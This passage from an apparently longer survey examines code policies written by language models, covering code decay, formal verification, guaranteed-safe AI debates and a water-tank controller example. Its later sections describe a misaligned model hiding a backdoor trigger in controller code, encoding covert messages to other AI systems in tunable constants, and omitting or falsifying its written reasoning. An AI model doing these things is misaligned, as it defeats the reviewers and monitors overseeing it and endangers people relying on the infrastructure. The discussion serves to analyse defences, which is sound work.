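Reading the code was more useful for finding a weakness. The policy for a maze game heads for the goal when the way is clear, and otherwise favours long open paths in roughly the right direction. It has no map and no memory. The researchers concluded that it could get out of narrow dead ends but might get stuck in wide ones, or in zigzag mazes where the player has to move away from the goal for a while. The case for inspectable policies depends on predictions like this, and this one came from a program short enough to print in a figure.

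### What repeated revision does to code

Coding agents improve most policies by editing them repeatedly, usually in a general-purpose language such as Python. If each edit makes the code a little messier, a policy that starts out clear may not stay clear.

In *CodeClash* (2025), language models write programs that compete in games, and revise the programs between rounds. The models decide what to work on and may build their own tools. Over 15 rounds, their codebases became steadily messier and more repetitive. The result is directly relevant because these programs are code policies, but nobody had asked the models to keep the code tidy.

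In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) measured the decline more closely. They gave 15 models 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages. At each stage, the agent received a new requirement and its own earlier code, but no record of the conversation that produced the code. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files, then extends it to handle other programming languages and more complicated search patterns.

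Their main measure, *erosion*, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overly complicated functions. They calculate the weight of each function as

weight = CC × √(lines of code)

where CC, the cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through the function. It is roughly the number of decisions plus one. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 5 and 16 lines, and another with a CC of 20 and 100 lines. Their weights are 20 and 200, so erosion is 200/220, or 0.91. A second measure, *verbosity*, is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy.

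Erosion rose in 77 per cent of the runs. The average number of highly complex functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7 per program. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to a single function over eight stages until it had grown from 38 lines to 240. Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 Python projects, most of them written mainly by people:

| | Agents | Python projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
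| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Share with rising erosion | 77% | 53% |

Each stage for the agents adds a whole feature, while a change to an existing project may be tiny, so the steps are not equivalent. The difference in average erosion is harder to attribute to this mismatch.

With instructions that listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which its program passed every test also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent. In most cases the code started out better but still got worse from stage to stage. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved over the course of the problems.

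#### Simplifying after every improvement

For the Atari games, Weng required Codex to simplify its program after each new best score without losing points. This rule has two advantages over a general request for clean code. Simplifying is a separate step, and the score shows immediately whether a deletion did any harm. A policy's task is also fixed, whereas the programs in *SlopCodeBench* had to do more at every stage, so code policies may decay more slowly than those programs did. Weng gives no measurements of his programs' complexity, so it is hard to know how well the rule worked.

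His Breakout program suggests that a higher-scoring program may need more adjustable settings. According to his published commands, the version that scored 387 used three, such as how far ahead of the ball to aim. The version that scored 864 used 13, including several that apply only after 432 points. Codex had simplified the program along the way, but these settings presumably remained because the score depended on them. Simplifying can remove unnecessary code, but it can't make a program shorter than its strategy requires or shorten the fitted constants.

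### Proof as a substitute for reading

People may still be able to prove something about a program that is too large for anyone to read. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases someone tries, a proof covers every possible case. A computer can check each of its steps, so people don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an early system for doing this with learned agents. VIPER trains a neural network to do a task, then trains a decision tree to copy the network, concentrating on situations where a wrong action would have serious consequences. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. A tree with 16 endings divides all possible observations into 16 groups and assigns one action to each, so a computer can check the groups one by one, whereas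 a large network has far too many cases to check this way.

The researchers proved that one of their trees never loses a simplified version of Pong, and that another keeps a pole balanced on a cart. Both scored as well as the networks they had copied. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) classes VIPER's trees as *surrogate models*, meaning readable imitations of a policy that people can't read. A proof about the tree protects people only if the tree chooses the actions. If a developer deploys the network and keeps the tree as an explanation, the network may still act in a rare situation in a way the tree never would.

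"Verification" is also used more loosely. In *Scheduling That Speaks*, a section on policy verification consists of a plot of 20,000 sampled decisions, in which the three rules form separate clusters. The plot may reassure a factory manager, but it doesn't prove anything about decisions that weren't sampled.

#### Proofs that a program can't crash

For most of the history of computing, proofs about real software took too much work for everyday use. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. Language models could make such proofs much less work by writing them along with the code.

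Suppose a language model proved that a robot's control program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. The proof wouldn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of mistake, so the program could still choose a wrong action.

If such proofs became easy to produce, the length of a policy would be less of an obstacle. A robot is safer if its control program can't crash. But the Montezuma's Revenge program could have a valid proof of this kind and still walk the player into a skull.

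#### What a proof of good behaviour would need

A proof about memory errors needs only the program and a description of the computer it runs on. The statement to prove is also much the same for every program. A proof that an agent behaves well needs a statement more like this one:

for every starting state and every disturbance, if s′ = f(s, π(o), w), the state never leaves the safe set

Here s is the state of the world, o is what the agent observes, π is the policy, w is a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and s′ is the next state. The coding agent wrote only the policy. Someone also has to define the safe set and supply f, an accurate model of how the world responds. And someone has to guarantee that o is correct, which is hard if o comes from a neural network that processes camera images.

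VIPER could do all this for Pong because the game's rules fully describe the environment and losing is easy to define. Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI aim to provide a model of the environment and a definition of failure for systems that act in the real world, where nobody has a complete model.

A mistake in the definition is especially dangerous because the proof will still be valid. In the sorting task of Merler and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's programs assigned cubes to bins by the wrong rule. Even with a valid proof that they followed that rule for any number of cubes, the programs would still have failed the task. People would have had to read the rule to catch the error.

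Useful statements about how an agent responds to what it observes fall between "never crashes" and "behaves well". In the StarCraft program of Zhang and colleagues, someone could prove that a ranged unit always retreats when the nearest visible close-combat enemy is within 2.8 map units. The statement would remain provable if the program grew to 10,000 lines, and a person could understand it without reading any of them. The guarantee would not cover an enemy that the unit can't see.

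## What code policies offer to alignment by interpretable design

The last premise of the argument for code policies is that understanding a program does much to make the agent safe. It rests on a more general strategy in *AI alignment*, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Much alignment research tries to correct or explain networks that are already trained. The alternative is to build systems to be interpretable by design, so that people can understand them from the start. Researchers have debated this approach since before language models could write policies, and most of their arguments also apply to code policies.

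### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

When a model is too complicated to understand, developers often train a simpler model to imitate it and call the imitation an explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that they should use an understandable model in the first place. If an explanation matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original, so the explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the original in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and people usually can't tell which cases those are.

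An imitation can also give the right answers for the wrong reasons. COMPAS is a commercial model that many US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that the simple model used race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race at all. It does use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, so a model fitted to its scores could use race even if COMPAS doesn't.

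COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). A model with three if-then rules, which use only age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests as well as COMPAS does.

Rudin concludes that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and readability, at least when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent. The team gained more from using models it could understand, because these helped it find mistakes in the data. Deep networks have a large advantage with images.

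Code policies have likewise done best when given quantities such as a ball's position, and worst when they had to recognise objects in photographs. But a bail model makes one prediction per person, while a policy acts thousands of times, and each action affects the situations the policy faces later. A reader can therefore understand every rule in a walking controller and still not foresee that it will fall. For this reason, Rudin's argument supports readable policies less strongly than readable predictive models.

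### Programs that carry proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that people should use powerful AI to discover knowledge and write software, but should run the software only if it comes with a proof of safety. Their plan works like this:

1. An AI system discovers how to do a task, for example by training a network.
2. People, with help from AI, write a specification of what the software must and must not do.
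3. An AI system writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. The two together are *proof-carrying code*.
4. The hardware checks the proof and refuses to run any program without a valid one.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose that an AI write a program along with a proof that it meets a specification. People don't have to trust the AI, because even a superintelligent system can't prove a false statement, and checking a proof takes little computation. They expect that the programs people deploy will "generally not be neural networks", since the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Their proposal is therefore close to a code policy, except that people only have to understand the specification, not the program itself.

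*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a wider family of proposals with three components. A *world model* predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The AI may be a network that nobody understands, provided the verifier can show that it meets the specification.

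Readable code has two possible roles in this scheme. Developers could replace a network with software that is easier to verify. Language models could also write the world model as a program, which experts would then audit. The second role may matter more, because a mistake in the world model undermines the proof for any policy, readable or not.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this risk. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

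(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in 10,000, the guarantee is about 90 per cent for 1,000 steps but only 37 per cent for 10,000. A controller that acts once a second takes 10,000 steps in less than three hours.

### The dispute over guarantees

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools. This objection doesn't apply to proofs about short programs, so it makes code policies look better than neural networks.

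His other main objection applies to programs too. A proof covers the world model, and someone still has to show that the model matches the world. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, warns that a proof may not apply to an AI's real behaviour because people may be wrong about how the world works. For example, according to a critic quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, engineers working on the lander that delivered the Perseverance rover to Mars had a guarantee that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but no proof about the landing itself.

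*In response to critiques* replies that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Engineers can also add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a safer backup program if they differ.

The two sides disagree about how widely this caution can be applied. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to require a proof that each sequence is safe for people. Hatfield-Dodds says such proofs would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The reply proposes a cruder test of whether any protein the sequence codes for could help a virus enter a human cell. This test would reject some useful gene therapies as well as dangerous viruses, and the reply concedes that the wider defence system built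 on it is too hard for current technology.

Critics also object that nobody can guarantee zero failures in the physical world. Martinez Suñe answers that the approach doesn't require that guarantee, because a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm.

The reply recommends the approach for electrical grids and supply chains but concedes that it doesn't suit chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for something as open as natural language. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could model human psychology cautiously enough to prove that an AI won't exploit it. The commenter also asks what fraction of economically valuable work would be left if AI were restricted to tasks that people can verify.

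#### A British programme changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024. Its original plan included funding specialised AI systems that could write formal models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would probably gain these abilities anyway. The programme moved to building better verification tools, and his leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for systems such as power grids and air traffic control.

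This progress addresses part of an older criticism, that AI would not make verification easier soon enough. But the critics already expected AI to help with proofs. They thought it was harder to model the world and define what counts as safe, and better proof-writing helps much less with those tasks.

In May 2026, Ammann reported in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme's political aims had also changed. It had hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". She now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, so the programme concentrates on making software and infrastructure harder to attack. She also points out that as machines produce more of the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to audit.

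The plan to require proofs for all powerful AI therefore looks less promising than it did, while verified software for particular jobs has become more practical. A code policy that runs one machine or one plant fits this narrower approach.

### A water tank as the favourable case

Writing a safety specification is routine for many industrial controllers, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, because engineers can name the outcome they want to avoid. Suppose a coding agent writes a program to run the pump that fills a water tank. The tank overflows at 1,000 litres, and the program aims to pump when electricity is cheap:

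```python
def control(reading, demand, price):
    if reading >= 950:
        return OFF
    return plan(reading, demand, price)
```

The world model needs only five assumptions:

- The pump adds at most 5 litres a second.
- Water never flows back into the tank from the customers' side.
- The sensor is wrong by at most 10 litres.
- The program runs once a second.
- The flow stops within 4 seconds of an OFF command.

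If the last reading was below 950, the true level was below 960. The tank can gain 5 litres before the next reading and another 20 while the flow stops, so the level stays below 985. The tank never overflows, whatever the customers do. The proof doesn't rely on predicting demand, which is the kind of caution *In response to critiques* describes.

Suppose someone then asks the agent to cut costs, and it raises the threshold from 950 to 990 so that the tank can store more cheap water. In the agent's simulator, the sensor is accurate and customers always use at least 4 litres a second. The level therefore rises by at most 1 litre a second and stays below 995, so the new program passes every test. But the tank could overflow if a blocked pipe stopped customers' use while the sensor read 10 litres too low. The tests don't cover this case, but a reader who sees the number 990 can find the problem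 with the same sum as before (990 + 10 + 5 + 20 = 1,025).

Reading the program can't show whether the assumptions are true. If the sensor sticks at 900, the program will keep filling the tank until it overflows. A monitor could catch this and stop the pump if the sensor reading hasn't changed after ten seconds of pumping.

#### What the rest of the program adds

The proof doesn't depend on what `plan` contains, so the tank wouldn't overflow even if that function were ten thousand lines long or a neural network. For a danger that people can name and measure, two readable lines around a network may therefore give the same guarantee as a fully readable policy.

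Engineers have a more flexible version of this arrangement, called the *black-box simplex architecture*. An advanced controller runs the system, and a simple backup controller can take over to bring it back to safety. At each step, the system's behavior is predicted a short way ahead, and control switches to the backup if the advanced controller is about to pass the point where the backup could still recover. A code policy would make a good backup, because a backup has to be dependable but doesn't have to match the best network's score.

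If `plan` is readable, people can catch dangers that the specification leaves out. For example, the program might let the tank run almost dry every evening while it waits for cheap electricity. This saves money and breaks no rule, but the fire service may need the water. A reader would have to know about the fire service to see the problem, but could then spot it in the code before a fire happens.

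### General assistants

Suppose the water company instead asks a language-model assistant to reduce the plant's costs. The assistant can send emails, order parts and change software. Nobody can list in advance all the ways it could do harm. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a simpler case, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on what people do with it, so the world model would have to cover a great deal of human life. Developers could require only that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes.

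If the assistant writes its programs at run time, the decisions stay in the language model, as they did in the Minecraft run. One program might cancel a maintenance contract and another might run the pump harder a week later. A reviewer could approve both without noticing that they are dangerous together. Reading each program would still catch some mistakes, such as an order for a thousand valves instead of ten.

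The boundary between a fixed controller and such an assistant is easy to cross. Hatfield-Dodds points out that someone can turn an AI tool into an agent by putting it in a simple loop and asking it for the best action each time. If the company lets a language model rewrite the tank controller every night, an engineer who read Monday's version knows little about Friday's. The safety value of a fixed code policy therefore depends on something outside the program, a rule that no new version runs until someone has checked it.

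### Programs from an author nobody trusts

A misaligned language model could write harmful code that looks harmless. For example, the model might add a condition to the tank controller that turns off the safety check when the sensor reads exactly 613.37 litres. Random testing would almost never produce that reading.

Something similar can happen in a network. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker can use cryptography to hide a trigger in a model, so that it is hard to find for anyone who doesn't already know it. An author could use cryptography in a program too, for instance by comparing a scrambled version of the reading with a stored value. A reader couldn't work out which reading activates the trigger, but could see that a pump controller has no reason to scramble its readings. This advantage shrinks as the program grows, because odd-looking code is easier to hide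 among thousands of lines.

An author can also hide information in choices that don't affect how well a program works. The best Breakout program has 13 adjustable settings. If each could take any of 1,000 values without changing the score, the chosen values could carry 13 × log₂(1,000), or about 130 bits, enough for a 16-character message to another AI system. *In response to critiques* suggests demanding a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The author could then communicate at most one bit, by giving the answer or refusing to. Few control tasks have only one good program, but the reply also allows a weaker version that limits how much choice the author has. For a code policy, developers could round every constant and let ordinary software choose the final values, which would destroy most such messages.

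The best general defence is that a fixed program does not change while people examine it. A company can freeze the file, give it to several reviewers, and run it in as many simulated emergencies as it likes. It can also use *property-based testing*, in which a tool generates large numbers of inputs and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool of this kind. For the tank, the rule would be that the pump is always off at readings of 950 or more. Such a tool might miss the special reading of 613.37, so it works best alongside a reader who can ask why that number is there.

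Developers can freeze and test both neural networks and code policies, but code also lets outsiders inspect the rule itself. Those inspectors may increasingly be other language models, since people have limited time. The shared habits that may help such models' programs cooperate in Overcooked could also lead the models to overlook the same flaw.

### What developers give up

Readable agents will make the world safer only if people use them. Hatfield-Dodds is happy to use explicit software where it outperforms machine learning, but he doubts that it will do so on the tasks machine learning does best. He expects that neural networks will still be used for some tasks, and the risks from those agents will still need to be addressed.

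Commercial incentives can favour opaque models even when those models perform no better than interpretable ones. A company can charge for each COMPAS prediction, but hardly anyone would pay for three rules that fit on a card. Rudin thinks only government policy can change this.

Code policies can be cheaper to run than a language model that chooses every move. *AutoHarness* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write complete policies for 16 one-player text games, which took about 89 rounds of revision on average. The finished programs cost almost nothing to run, while tests of GPT-5.2 on the same games cost about $640. *AutoHarness* didn't try writing complete policies for two-player games, where a good policy often has to search through an opponent's possible replies.

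#### The trade in Hanabi

A developer might be tempted to give up a readable agent for a higher score. In Hanabi, the hybrid network that Chirra and colleagues trained scored 24.3 in self-play, while the readable program by Fable that guided its training scored 21.8, about 10 per cent lower.

After training, the developer still has the program and may want to use it as a guide to the network, but Rudin's objection then applies in full. The network scores its extra points by making choices that the program wouldn't, so the program is least reliable where the network's skill matters most. Even if the network chose the program's action 95 per cent of the time, independently at each turn, the program would correctly predict a sequence of 60 actions only about one time in 20.

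A developer could keep the network and still guarantee one behavior with a short, readable rule. Three wrong plays end a game of Hanabi, and Chirra and colleagues then count the score as zero. The rule could let the network play freely until the team has made two wrong plays, and after that allow it to play a card only if the hints prove that the card fits. If all the players followed the rule, the team would never make a third wrong play. The rule would lose the team some points, because good players sometimes take justified risks, but probably fewer than replacing the whole network would. It would not explain the meaning of the network's hints.

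A bad game of Hanabi hurts nobody, so a developer has little reason to accept a lower score in exchange for readable code. A water company might be willing to pay 2 per cent more for electricity if it could show a regulator why the tank can't overflow. Chirra and colleagues expect that better language models may reduce the gap in Hanabi, which would make the choice easier. On tasks such as image recognition, where programs are much further behind, few developers would choose readable code unless the law required it.

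### Looking inside the network instead

Researchers study the language model itself in two main ways. In *mechanistic interpretability*, they try to work out which computations inside a network produce its behaviour. In *reasoning monitoring*, they check the text that a language model writes while it works through a problem, often using another model.

Suppose an inspector wants to know why the coding agent raised the tank's threshold to 990. Each method could supply a different part of the answer:

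| Method | What it could reveal about the tank | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | The tank can overflow if customers stop using water | Why the agent made the change |
| Monitoring written reasoning | The agent wrote that its simulator never tests this case | Anything the agent didn't write down |
| Mechanistic interpretability | The model represented the danger internally but didn't mention it | Any computation that researchers can't yet interpret |

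Of the three, only the code lets an inspector prove what the controller will do with every possible reading. It is also the only direct evidence about the controller, since the language model is no longer involved once the program is running. But the inspector can't tell from the code whether an error was accidental or deliberate. That matters if the same model has written fifty other controllers, because a model that hid one danger may have hidden more.

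Written reasoning is the easiest place to look for a motive. In the Minecraft run, all four players jumped to their deaths for a reason that was clear from their notes but not from their code alone. In their experiments, Chirra and colleagues required each coding agent to log the idea behind every revision, the test results, and its reason for keeping or rejecting the change. Developers of code policies could require such a log with little extra effort. However, a model may leave out its real reason or give a false one, and it can do some of its reasoning without writing it down.

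Mechanistic interpretability examines a model's internals instead of relying on what it writes, so it has the best chance of exposing a danger that is represented inside the model but hidden by its output. It can so far explain large networks only in part, and an inspector who finds no danger can't conclude that the network is safe. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that it will eventually convert what a network has learned into ordinary code that people can verify. Such a conversion would go further than training a decision tree to copy a network's outputs, because the new program would also follow the network's method. If it worked for large networks, developers could train an agent in the usual way and still end up with a code policy.

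Developers can apply both methods to the agents they already have, which is a practical advantage over code policies. The water company's general assistant has no finished program that contains its future decisions, so an inspector would have to rely mostly on its written reasoning and on whatever researchers can find inside the model. With the tank controller, an engineer can work out by hand from the code whether the tank can overflow, without knowing anything about the model that wrote it.
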